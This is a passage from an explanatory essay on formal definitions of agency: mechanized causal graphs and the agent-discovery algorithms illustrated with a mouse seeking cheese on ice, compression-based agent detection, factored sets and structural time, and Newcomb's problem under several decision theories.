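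Repetition also explains why the two arrows into the decision rule seem to run backward in time. The mouse finds the cheese at the end of a round, yet the cheese mechanism affects the rule for the round's first step. Kenton and colleagues derive an arrow of this kind from two rounds of play on a slot machine, and the same steps work for the mouse. In round one, the cheese mechanism affects whether the mouse finds cheese, and what it finds affects its decision rule in round two, so these arrows all point forward in time. When the object-level variables of round one are left out, the chain from the cheese mechanism through the first outcome to the second decision rule becomes a single arrow. The last step merges the two rounds' copies of each mechanism, so that setting the cheese mechanism means setting it in both rounds, and measuring the decision rule means measuring it in the second. The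 resulting one-round graph has an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule, which looks backward only because the graph no longer shows the rounds in which the mouse learned.

### Finding the arrows by experiment

Algorithm 1 takes every ordered pair of variables, fixes all the others by intervention, varies the first variable and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If they change under at least one choice of settings, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs, including these:

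- *D* and *X*. With *p* at 0.75, changing the choice from left to right raises the chance of ending up on the right from 0.25 to 0.75, so there is an arrow.
- *D* and *U*. With the mouse's position fixed, its choice makes no difference to whether it finds cheese, so there is no arrow.
- The ice mechanism and the decision rule. With *q* at 0.9, changing *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an arrow.
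- The cheese mechanism and the decision rule. With *p* at 0.75, changing *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so there is an arrow.
- The decision rule and the ice mechanism. Forcing the mouse to go left in every round doesn't make the ice any more or less slippery, so there is no arrow.

A single change of behaviour is enough to establish an arrow, but an experimenter has to try many settings before concluding that two variables have no arrow between them. If *q* falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still finds the cheese 55% of the time, so the mouse doesn't switch. If *p* is 0.5, it doesn't matter to the mouse where the cheese lies.

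In a reply under his and his colleagues' online summary of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The square accounts for the pairs of variables, but the algorithm as written also goes through every combination of settings for the remaining variables, and the number of combinations multiplies with each variable added. Faster methods exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions.

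### Cheese as the goal, position as the means

The two arrows into the decision rule look alike so far, although one concerns what the mouse wants and the other only how it gets it. Algorithm 1 tells them apart by applying a two-part test to every arrow between mechanisms. The test uses *structural mechanism interventions*, which change a variable's rule so that it ignores the variable's direct causes. Because these interventions change rules, the agent can find out about them and adapt.

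An arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the rule for a variable *V* is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions. First, the rule for *V* must still respond to the mechanism of *W* when *W* is cut off from everything it directly affects. This shows that *W* matters for its own sake, not only for its effects. Second, the rule for *V* must stop responding when *V* is cut off from everything it directly affects. This shows that the rule was responding because of *V*'s effects.

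The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule meets both conditions. *U* affects nothing else in the graph, so the first condition requires no cuts, and the decision rule still responds to the cheese mechanism. For the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, for instance by carrying the mouse to a side picked by a coin toss. Choosing left and choosing right then give the same chance of cheese, so moving the cheese no longer changes the decision rule.

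The arrow from the ice mechanism doesn't meet the first condition. To cut *X* off from its effect, the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by giving the mouse cheese in half of all rounds wherever it is. The mouse's choice then can't improve its chances of getting cheese, which was its only reason to respond to the ice, so changing the ice doesn't change its decision rule.

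Suppose instead that the sun warms the right-hand square, and a second mouse, which is not in the paper, values being there for its own sake, half as much as it values cheese. If cheese were handed out at random, this mouse would still go right when *p* is 0.75 and left when *p* is 0.25, because those choices give it the best chance of reaching the warm square. The arrow from the ice mechanism would then also be terminal, and *X* would be one of the mouse's goals.

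The second part of the test excludes responses unrelated to purpose. If slippery ice also made the cheese slide from right to left, the cheese mechanism would respond to the ice mechanism. This response would persist because *U* has no effects to cut, so the arrow would not be terminal.

### Labelling decisions and utilities

Algorithm 2 turns the mechanized graph into a *game graph*, which drops the mechanisms and labels the remaining variables as decisions, utilities or chance variables. For each terminal edge, it labels the variable whose rule responds as a decision and the other variable as a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables. For the live mouse, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is a chance variable. The clockwork mouse has no terminal edges, so the algorithm finds no agent. The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes.

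Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges links them. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system that makes two decisions in a row, each of which a person can override before it takes effect. The override corresponds to the ice in the mouse example. A single utility has terminal edges to both decision rules, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. An earlier diagram of this system included the decision rule among the ordinary variables, which made it look as if the agent observed each override before acting. The mechanized graph shows that the agent observes only the current state, although its decision rule is adapted to how overrides usually work.

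The labels show what an agent cares about but not whether it wants more or less of it. A mouse that hated cheese would go left when *q* is 0.9 and right when *q* is 0.1, but its mechanized graph would have the same arrows as that of a mouse that likes cheese. Telling the two mice apart requires checking which way each one switches when *q* changes.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a utility as a function of ordinary variables instead of a separate variable, which makes the direction explicit. Its example is two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If each utility were its own variable, the two would constrain each other logically, which a causal graph can't properly represent. Two functions can both take the same count of bicycles as input. Under this definition, every variable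 is trivially an agent, because if its utility is constant, all its choices are equally good. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which again excludes the clockwork mouse.

### From a game graph back to a mechanized graph

Algorithm 3 starts with a game graph and works out which mechanized graph the experiments should produce. For each decision, it adds an imaginary extra cause to every other variable in turn. It uses d-separation to check whether this extra cause is connected to any of the agent's utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and everything the agent observes before making it. If so, the algorithm draws an arrow from that variable's mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's utilities and the decision affects it along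 a path that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

In the mouse example, an extra cause of *X* would affect *U* through *X*, so the algorithm restores the arrow from the ice mechanism. It also restores the arrow from the cheese mechanism, and only the cheese arrow is terminal.

Suppose the mouse sees where the cheese is before it chooses, and a new variable *C* records this location. Algorithm 3 then draws no arrow from the mechanism of *C* to the decision rule, because knowing *C* blocks the path from an extra cause of *C* to *U*. Leaving out the arrow is correct, since a mouse that can see the cheese follows the rule "go to the side with the cheese", whichever side the cheese is usually on. The mouse would still change its rule in response to the ice, because it should choose the side without the cheese when *p* is 0.25. An experimenter who only changed how often the cheese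 was on each side would miss this agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their main theorem, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original game graph. The opposite order can lose information, because a game graph cannot represent an arrow into the mechanism of a non-decision variable, such as the arrow from slippery ice to sliding cheese.

### Five assumptions

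The main theorem states that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

1. Decisions and utilities divide neatly into agents. If one links each decision to the utilities it affects, leaving out those it reaches only through another utility of the same agent, each connected group must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. This excludes agents that share a utility and agents whose decisions don't affect what they value.
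2. Every agent responds optimally to whatever the experimenter changes. This excludes agents that make mistakes or don't notice the change.
3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. This excludes a mouse that switches sides on a whim.
4. Terminal edges lead only to the rules of decisions. This excludes anything that would pass the test without being a decision.
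5. The experimenter can make each variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes. For *X*, this includes ice that always takes the mouse where it chose, always takes it to the opposite side, or always takes it to the same square. The assumption excludes systems with rules that nobody can rewrite, such as the law by which a stone falls.

The mouse shows how the proof uses these assumptions. The fifth allows the experimenter to make the ice perfectly firm and always put the cheese on the right. The second implies that the mouse then goes right, and that it goes left if the cheese is always on the left, so its rule responds to the cheese mechanism. If the experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, both directions are equally good. The third assumption implies that the mouse now sticks to one direction wherever the cheese is, so the edge from the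 cheese mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal. Without that assumption, the mouse might change direction when the cheese moves, and the algorithm would then discard the terminal edge and miss the decision. If more variables lie between a decision and a utility, the experimenter can make each one copy the one before it, and the same argument applies.

Only a utility variable's mechanism can have an outgoing terminal edge. Once the experimenter has cut any other variable off from its effects, changing that variable's mechanism doesn't change any agent's utility, so no agent has a reason to adapt.

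Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and give two examples that violate it. In one, a robot assists a person and both have the same utility, but only the person knows what it depends on. Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, one agent's choice affects only what a second agent receives, while the second agent's choice affects what the first receives. The first agent could influence its own outcome if the second adapted to the first's decision rule, as when people are generous in the hope of being treated generously. The algorithm nevertheless labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanized graph is right in both examples and that Algorithm 2 introduces the error when translating it.

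Read literally, the assumption also excludes the mouse that likes the warm square, because its only path to the cheese passes through a position it also values. The assumptions guarantee a correct graph, but the algorithm can succeed without them, and it would label this mouse correctly. With *p* at 0.75, the mouse goes right when *q* is 0.9 and left when *q* is 0.1, so both *X* and *U* have terminal edges.

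The theorem implies that the algorithm never mistakes a chance variable for a decision, but the proof takes this directly from the fourth assumption. The proof therefore doesn't establish that everything that adapts to its effects is an agent, which is a matter of definition. Kenton and colleagues present the assumption as a weak form of the common principle in causal modelling that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country. They point out that the principle fails for agents' decision rules, so methods that rely on it may give wrong results on data about societies or AI systems in training.

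Finding a decision requires much less if false positives are acceptable. The list of variables must include a utility that the decision affects, or a variable through which the decision affects one, and the agent must care about this variable enough for it to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change the rules so that a different policy becomes best, and the agent must be able to respond to the change. A mouse that goes the wrong way one time in ten would still meet these conditions, since it would mostly go right when the cheese is on the right and left when it is on the left.

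Algorithm 2 gives the same labels whether an agent adapts well or badly, as long as its response shows up in the experiments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. One measure of effectiveness is regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. If *q* fell to 0.1 and the mouse kept going to the right, its regret would be 0.4 cheeses per round.

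### Recognizing an agent from a record of its behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) developed the compression-based definition that Kenton and colleagues criticize. Its method needs no experiments. It compares two ways to describe a system's past behavior. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The method starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

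Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the record was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The agent description also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The device description fit better when the triangle ran in circles or simply turned at every wall.

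Kenton and colleagues object that very simple choices leave nothing to compress, and the mouse example shows this exactly. Suppose the mouse chooses right in each of *T* rounds. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, a device with an unknown bias toward one side produces this record with probability 1/(*T* + 1). An agent that seeks cheese and makes mistakes at an unknown rate produces it with the same probability, so the odds between the two remain even however long the record is. The same holds for any other sequence of lefts and rights, as long as the ice and the cheese follow the same rules throughout.

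A record that includes a change of rules can favor the agent description. Suppose we record ten rounds with the cheese mostly on the right, and the mouse goes right every time. The rules then change so that the cheese is mostly on the left. After the mouse has learned of the change, we record ten more rounds, and it goes left every time. Under the agent description, this record has a probability of 1 in 21. If the mouse is instead a device that can't distinguish the two periods, the probability is about 1 in 3.9 million. If it is a device with a separate rule for each period, the probability is 1 in 121, so the agent description is still favored by about 6 to 1.

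Orseau and colleagues' method can therefore recognize adaptation if the record happens to include some, whereas Kenton and colleagues' experiments produce the changes that an agent would adapt to. Observation works even where nobody can alter the rules, but the observer has to supply a set of possible goals and a model of the environment. Algorithm 1 needs neither, although it can only find goals that are on its list of variables.

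### Who separates rules from variables?

Ryan Carey, who had earlier worked on causal influence diagrams with co-author Tom Everitt, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary. He accepted that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but pointed out that physical systems don't come with this division. One first needs to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representations of what the agent's actions do. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

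Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but said repetition provides a natural one. Given only the object-level variables of a repeated game, one can obtain the mechanisms by leaving out early rounds and merging the copies, as in the slot machine example. He attributed the reflex and the ant's behaviour to evolution, which would have produced different reflexes and behaviour in a different world.

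This reply works for the mouse because every round has the same structure and the mouse learns only between rounds. It doesn't help with one-off situations or agents that change their rule partway through a round. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others who know this should take it into account. An object-level variable then affects a mechanism, which mechanized graphs don't allow. Algorithm 1 reports an error if it finds such an arrow. Leventov also argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if one can't intervene on it and can observe it only through its object-level variable.

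Everitt cared that one could run the experiment in principle, because this gives claims about agents a definite meaning even if nobody runs it. He said he had never meant the method as a program that lists all the agents in an environment. The paper's stated aim has also become narrower. Its first abstract presented an algorithm for discovering agents from data. The later abstract, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, refers to discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

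## The same mouse described by a factored set

A mechanized graph shows the difference between the live mouse and the clockwork mouse as two arrows between mechanisms. Factored sets have no arrows or mechanism variables. Whether they can show the difference depends on which facts one counts as factors.

### Five factors and 32 worlds

The translation of causal graphs by Garrabrant and colleagues gives *D* → *X* → *U* five factors with two values each, one for each variable and each setting of its direct causes:

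- which way the mouse chooses to go;
- where it ends up if it chooses left;
- where it ends up if it chooses right;
- whether it finds cheese if it ends up on the left;
- whether it finds cheese if it ends up on the right.

The factors have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each combination is a world. In each world, one reads off the choice, then the position factor for that choice, then the cheese factor for that position. The history of *D* therefore contains one factor, the history of *X* contains three, and the history of *U* contains all five. The choice comes strictly before the position, and the position strictly before the cheese, as in the graph.

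Some of these worlds cannot occur in Kenton and colleagues' example, where the cheese is always in exactly one of the two squares. The factors here are independent, so both squares contain cheese with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and neither does with the same probability. The probabilities of *D*, *X* and *U* are still correct because the mouse visits only one side per round.

The bigger difficulty is that this factored set has no variable for the ice and cheese probabilities, *p* and *q*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each distribution that fits the graph corresponds to exactly one product distribution on the factored set, so *p* and *q* are weights on the values of the factors. If *p* drops from 0.75 to 0.25, the weights change, but the worlds, factors and histories stay the same. A variable is a partition of the worlds, and all 32 worlds exist at both values of *p*, so no partition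 can separate the worlds where *p* is 0.75 from those where it is 0.25.

"The mouse would go left if the ice usually carried it the wrong way" is then a comparison between two distributions, not a fact about any variable in the set. Within each distribution, the choice is independent of the other four factors for both the live mouse and the clockwork mouse, so the two mice have the same factored set.

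### Rules as factors

Adaptation becomes expressible if the rules themselves differ from world to world. The following construction, which doesn't appear in the published papers, has four factors:

- The *ice rule* determines how the mouse's position depends on its choice. The ice either takes the mouse where it chose, takes it to the opposite side, always takes it left or always takes it right.
- The *cheese rule* determines how finding cheese depends on position. The cheese is on the right, on the left, in both squares or in neither.
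- The *slip* reverses the position that the ice rule gives, with probability 0.25.
- The *surprise* reverses whether the mouse finds cheese, with probability 0.1.

This makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 worlds. Each rule has four settings because there are four deterministic functions from one two-valued variable to another, and Kenton and colleagues' fifth assumption requires all four to be available. If the ice takes the mouse where it chose and the cheese is on the right, going right finds cheese with probability 0.70, as before.

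The choice is no longer a factor. The mouse knows both rules but not the slip or the surprise in the coming round, and it picks the direction with the better chance of cheese. If the chances are equal, it goes right.

| Ice rule | Cheese on right | Cheese on left | Cheese in both | Cheese in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the mouse where it chose | right | left | right | right |
| takes it to the opposite side | left | right | right | right |
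| always takes it left | right | right | right | right |
| always takes it right | right | right | right | right |

Neither rule determines the choice by itself, so the history of the choice consists of both rules. The history of the position contains both rules and the slip, and the history of finding cheese contains all of these and the surprise. So in structural time, the cheese rule comes strictly before the choice, the choice strictly before the position, and the position strictly before finding cheese.

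A clockwork mouse goes right in all 64 worlds, so its choice is constant and has an empty history. If the toymaker also sold a model that turns left, which model the mouse is would be a fifth factor, and the only factor in the history of its choice. In both cases, the history of the live mouse's choice includes the two rules and the history of the clockwork mouse's choice does not.

### The terminal-edge test as a statement about histories

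Using the rules as factors, we can restate the test for terminal edges. In a mechanized graph, an experimenter fixes some rules and checks whether the decision rule still responds to changes in another rule. In the factored set, we keep only the worlds where the fixed rules have the chosen settings and check whether the other rule is in the conditional history of the choice. The mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so its choice and its decision rule are effectively the same.

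An arrow from the rule for *W* to the rule for *V* is then terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. The rule for *W* is in the conditional history of the rule for *V* under some settings that make everything ignore *W*.
2. The rule for *W* is not in that conditional history under any settings that make everything ignore *V*.

The cheese rule meets both conditions. Nothing depends on finding cheese in any case, and in the first row of the table the choice varies with the cheese rule. In the last two rows, where the ice ignores the choice, the mouse always goes right. Garrabrant proves that a variable's conditional history is empty exactly when the variable is constant on the event in question, so in these rows the choice's history is empty and no longer includes the cheese rule.

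The ice rule fails the first condition. Keeping only the last two columns makes finding cheese independent of position, but in those columns the mouse again always goes right. By this test, finding cheese is therefore the goal and the position is a means, which matches the result of Algorithm 1.

The conditional history is empty because the mouse has a fixed way of breaking ties. If it tossed a coin to break them, the toss would be another factor and would stay in the history when the ice made the choice irrelevant. The mouse would still pass the test, since the second condition concerns only the cheese rule. But if it headed for the cheese out of habit whenever its choice made no difference, the cheese rule would stay in the history too, and the test would miss the decision. Kenton and colleagues' third assumption excludes this kind of mouse.

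The translation also requires the fixed rules to be factors. Suppose the owner puts the cheese on one side, and the ice either takes the mouse and the cheese to their intended sides or sends each to the opposite side. The cheese rule then depends on both the owner and the ice. The mouse should always head for the side the owner chose, because the cheese is there on good ice, and on bad ice both slide to the other side. So the history of the mouse's choice contains only the owner's decision.

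If an experimenter nailed the cheese down and then changed the ice, the mouse would switch direction, so the experimenter would draw an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. Selecting worlds can't reproduce this experiment, because fixing where the owner put the cheese and where it ended up leaves only one possible setting of the ice. Conditioning on a rule is equivalent to setting it from outside only if the rule doesn't depend on anything else.

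### The model before the choice

Garrabrant suggests that the future affects the past through an agent's model of the future. Taken literally, this would put a loop in the mouse's causal graph, with arrows from finding cheese to the choice, from the choice to the position, and from the position back to finding cheese.

In *Saving Time*, his post for MIRI, he proposes solving this by distinguishing the effects from an abstract model of them. The model comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the actual effects. He thinks of the model as a coarser version of the effects, with most of the detail left out.

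Such a pair of variables is hard to represent in an ordinary causal graph. The detailed version determines the coarse one, which suggests an arrow from detailed to coarse, but Garrabrant needs the coarse version to come first. Even with the arrow reversed, one can add a second copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one. The two copies always have the same value, so nothing in the graph prevents swapping them.

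In a factored set, a coarser variable never comes later than a finer one, because any factors that determine the finer one also determine the coarser one. Factored sets also avoid the problem of the two copies, since two variables that always agree are the same partition.

For the mouse, the model is its knowledge of the two rules. This is a coarser version of the full state of the world after the round, which also includes the slip and the surprise. The model and the choice have the same history, so they are simultaneous. Both come strictly before the position and the cheese, so the loop is gone. If the mouse broke ties by tossing a coin, the model would come strictly before the choice.

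Coarseness explains less in this example than Garrabrant's proposal suggests. The mouse wants to predict whether it will find cheese, but its model isn't a coarser version of that outcome, because finding cheese doesn't reveal the rules. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that if a model is only a noisy approximation of what happens, the argument from coarseness doesn't show that the model comes first. The rules come before finding cheese because they help determine whether the mouse finds it. The mechanized graph removes the loop in the same way, by separating the cheese rule from the cheese found in a particular round and letting only the rule influence the decision.

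Kenton and colleagues consider their definition close to Garrabrant's, and they also find his idea in the proceedings of a cybernetics conference published in 1951. The factored-set description of the mouse supports the comparison with respect to the direction of influence. In both accounts, a rule that will still hold later influences the choice, and no future event has to cause anything.

The accounts differ on how the rule influences the choice. Garrabrant's agent has a model of the consequences, whereas Kenton and colleagues require only that behavior adapts. A mouse that repeats whatever brought it cheese in earlier rounds, without any idea why it worked, would pass their test.

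Garrabrant's harder example involves two computer programs that play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and it isn't clear which should come first. Garrabrant suggests that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before both actual computations.

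A factored set that contains only these two programs can't express this order. The programs' behavior is mathematically certain, so every variable is constant, every history is empty and all the variables are simultaneous. Expressing the order would require worlds that differ in which mathematical statements are true, and factors that determine those differences. Garrabrant hopes for such a theory but doesn't have one, partly because of the problem with equal probabilities over four worlds.

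### Telegraphs and dominoes

The live mouse's choice has earlier facts in its history, but so do many things that aren't agents. Suppose a record covers many barns, each with a mouse. The ice takes the mouse where it chose in 80% of barns and to the opposite side in the rest. Independently of this, the cheese is mostly on the right in 30% of barns and mostly on the left in the others. The mice then choose right in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of barns. The telegraph example has the same numbers, with the cheese rule as the bit sent, the ice rule as whether the line flips it, and the choice as the bit received.

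The argument used for the telegraph therefore applies here and places both rules strictly before the choice. It has an advantage over Algorithm 1 because it needs only records of barns that already differ, so nobody has to change the ice. But the bit at the end of a telegraph line also depends on two earlier facts, even though it isn't an agent's decision.

A more specific criterion might be that the rule for a later event is in the history of an earlier one. The cheese rule is in the history of the mouse's choice, but some rows of dominoes also meet this criterion. Suppose there are three dominoes and three factors: whether someone pushes the first, whether the dominoes stand close enough to hit one another, and whether the third is glued to the table. The second domino falls if someone pushes the first and the spacing is close. The third falls if the second falls and the third isn't glued.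 The spacing is part of the rule for the third domino, and it is in the history of the second, which comes strictly before the third.

The translated terminal-edge test excludes the dominoes. In worlds where the third domino is glued down, the second has no effect on it but still depends on the spacing. In worlds where the ice makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, that choice no longer depends on the cheese rule. The conditional histories therefore distinguish the two cases, although the unconditional order doesn't.

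Garrabrant has also proposed *conditional time*, in which one variable is before another, given an event, if the first's conditional history is contained in the second's. He told Filan that he vaguely hoped to define agents as systems for which different orders of time disagree. They disagree for the mouse, whose choice normally comes strictly after the cheese rule but comes strictly before it where the ice does not depend on the choice, because the choice then has an empty history.

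Unfortunately, the dominoes show a reversal too. If nobody pushes the first domino, the second always stays up, so its conditional history is empty and it comes strictly before the spacing. The order reverses for the mouse when its choice loses its effects, but for the second domino when it loses its cause. Structural time can't distinguish these cases, because the ice rule and the push are both just factors in the relevant variable's history. To tell them apart, one has to know that the ice rule governs what happens after the choice. Kenton and colleagues build this knowledge into their graphs by pairing every object-level variable with its own mechanism.

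### If the mouse had gone left

Suppose the ice takes the mouse where it chose to go, the cheese is on the right, and there is no slip and no surprise. The mouse goes right and finds the cheese. What would have happened if it had gone left?

Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. There is then only one way to suppose that the variable was different, which is to change those factors to match and leave the rest alone. Any single factor is counterfactable because its history is just itself. The mouse's choice is not counterfactable, because the mouse goes left under two of the sixteen combinations of rules. Supposing that it went left could mean that the cheese was on the left or that the ice was taking it to the opposite side.

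Both readings give the same chance of finding cheese, 0.70, because the mouse goes left only when that is the better choice. But if an experimenter pushed the mouse left and changed nothing else, it would find cheese only 30% of the time. None of the 64 worlds corresponds to this experiment. The mouse adapts perfectly, so the set contains no worlds in which it makes a mistake, such as going left when the cheese is on the right and the ice takes it where it chose.

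A fifth factor can supply the missing worlds. This factor is a hand that leaves the mouse alone, pushes it left or pushes it right, which brings the number of worlds to 192. The hand resembles the three-valued factor in Garrabrant's example with three bits. Because the hand is a factor, it is counterfactable. A push to the left under the original rules gives the experimenter's answer of 0.30.

The hand also lets the factored set show structurally that the mouse's direction doesn't affect where the ice takes it. The direction is the mouse's choice unless the hand pushes it. If the ice always takes the mouse to the same side, the direction and the position have no factor in common. If the ice takes the mouse where it chose, they share the hand. The dominoes need a similar factor, a finger that can tip the second one. If the third domino is glued, it shares no factor with the second. If nobody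 pushes the first, the second and third still share the finger, so the factored set now distinguishes losing effects from losing causes.

But the modeler has to include the hand and the finger, and know which factors they are. In Kenton and colleagues' framework, the modeler assumes from the start that an experimenter can set every variable. A factored set doesn't have this assumption built in, so it needs an extra factor for each variable that someone might want to set independently of its usual causes.

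### Rules that respond to each other

The mouse is the only agent in its barn. If there were two agents that adapted to each other, a mechanized graph would have a cycle between their decision rules. Structural time has no equivalent of this cycle, because two rules cannot each be strictly before the other. If each is before the other, their histories are equal and the rules are simultaneous.

A standard model of two competing firms shows what this leaves out. Both sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and each has a cost of 0 or 3 per unit. A firm's most profitable output is half of what remains when one subtracts its own cost and the other firm's output from 12. For each pair of costs, exactly one pair of outputs satisfies both firms:

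| Cost of firm 1 | Cost of firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the two costs are the factors, there are four worlds. Each firm's output takes a different value in each world, so each output puts every world in a group of its own. The two outputs are therefore the same partition. The factored set has a single variable where the mechanized graph has two decision rules in a cycle.

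This follows from a view that Garrabrant described to Filan as "variable non-realism". He holds that a variable is only the information it carries, so if two variables are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third one depends on. For the two firms, however, the question has a practical answer. If the costs are 3 and 0 and a regulator orders firm 1 to produce 4 units instead of 2, firm 2 will reduce its output from 5 to 4. If the firms were instead branches of a cartel whose manager had assigned them the outputs in the table, firm 2 would still produce 5, as instructed. The competitors and the cartel have the same factored set over the four worlds.

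As with the mouse, adding factors can restore the difference between the competitors and the cartel. Suppose each firm has a regulator who may or may not fix its output. Among competitors, each regulator is then in the history of the other firm's output, while in the cartel each regulator affects only one branch. The factored set can now express that the competitors respond to each other, but it still places their outputs at the same point in structural time.

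Some games have more than one solution. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right. Kenton and colleagues assume a unique solution, which excludes such cases. In a factored set, every variable has exactly one value in each world, so one can include the drivers only by adding a factor for the convention they follow. This factor does not belong to either driver's rule alone.

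## Newcomb's problem: agents whose decision rule is predicted

The two competing firms in the example each adapt to what the other usually does. A predictor also adapts to someone else's decision rule, but it finishes adapting before that person acts. Decision theorists have studied this situation mainly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor examined the player and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Its predictions have been right 99% of the time, both for people who took one box and for people who took two.

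*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act whose expected payoff, given that the player takes it, is highest. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that the player takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 given that the player takes both. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

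*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects, which here is taking both boxes. The million is already in the box or not when the player chooses. If it is there with probability *m*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *m*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *m* is. The reasoning is the same as for Cheryl's banana, which was a sign of bad news but not a cause of it. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who reason like this nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one box nearly always leave with a million.

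The dispute is still open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it has lasted because people don't ask how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age, school grades and place of birth. It could be accurate enough for the two theories to disagree, and Neal thinks the player should then clearly take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, players can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and a simulated player's choice causes the million to be there. In that case, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

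### Separating the rule from the act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the problem with three object-level variables: the player's choice *D*, the prediction *P* and the money *U*. *D* and *P* each have an arrow to *U*, but there is no arrow between them, because the prediction is made before the choice and the player doesn't see it before choosing. An ordinary causal graph would need a hidden common cause, such as the player's predisposition, to explain why *D* and *P* match so often. In the mechanized graph, the player's decision rule takes this role, with one arrow to *D* and another to the mechanism of *P*.

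For the mouse on the ice, every arrow between mechanisms led into the decision rule. Here an arrow leads out of it, since what the predictor does depends on what kind of player it examines. The rule and the act can then come apart, if something overrides the player at the last moment. The expected payoffs are:

| Decision rule | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
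| take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In causal decision theory, the player evaluates an act by intervening on it. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the rule, and the player compares the two payoffs in the same row. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either row. In evidential decision theory, the player conditions on the act, which reveals the rule, so the player compares the top left payoff with the bottom right one.

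A third option is to intervene on the rule. This leads to the same comparison as conditioning on the act, but does so because the rule causally affects the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues use this operation to define *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had described less formally as choosing how all instances of one's decision procedure should behave.

### Six decision theories

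A variant with two transparent boxes shows that it also matters whether players take account of what they see. The predictor now fills the second box if and only if it expects that the player would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. A decision rule has to cover both cases:

| If the box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | 99% | $990,000 |
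| take one | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| take both | take one | 1% | $10,010 |
| take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |

If the player can see the million before choosing, evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that the player should take both boxes, because the choice can't reveal anything about a box whose contents are visible. But players who would take both boxes on seeing the million almost always find the box that could have held it empty. Followers of either theory would accept a binding commitment to take only the million if offered one in advance.

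A decision theory is *updateless* if it selects the commitment its followers would have wanted to make, even when they had no chance to make one. MacDermott and colleagues show that this requires the player both to choose a rule instead of an act and to stop conditioning on the observation. A player who chooses a rule but still takes it as given that the box is full will again take both boxes.

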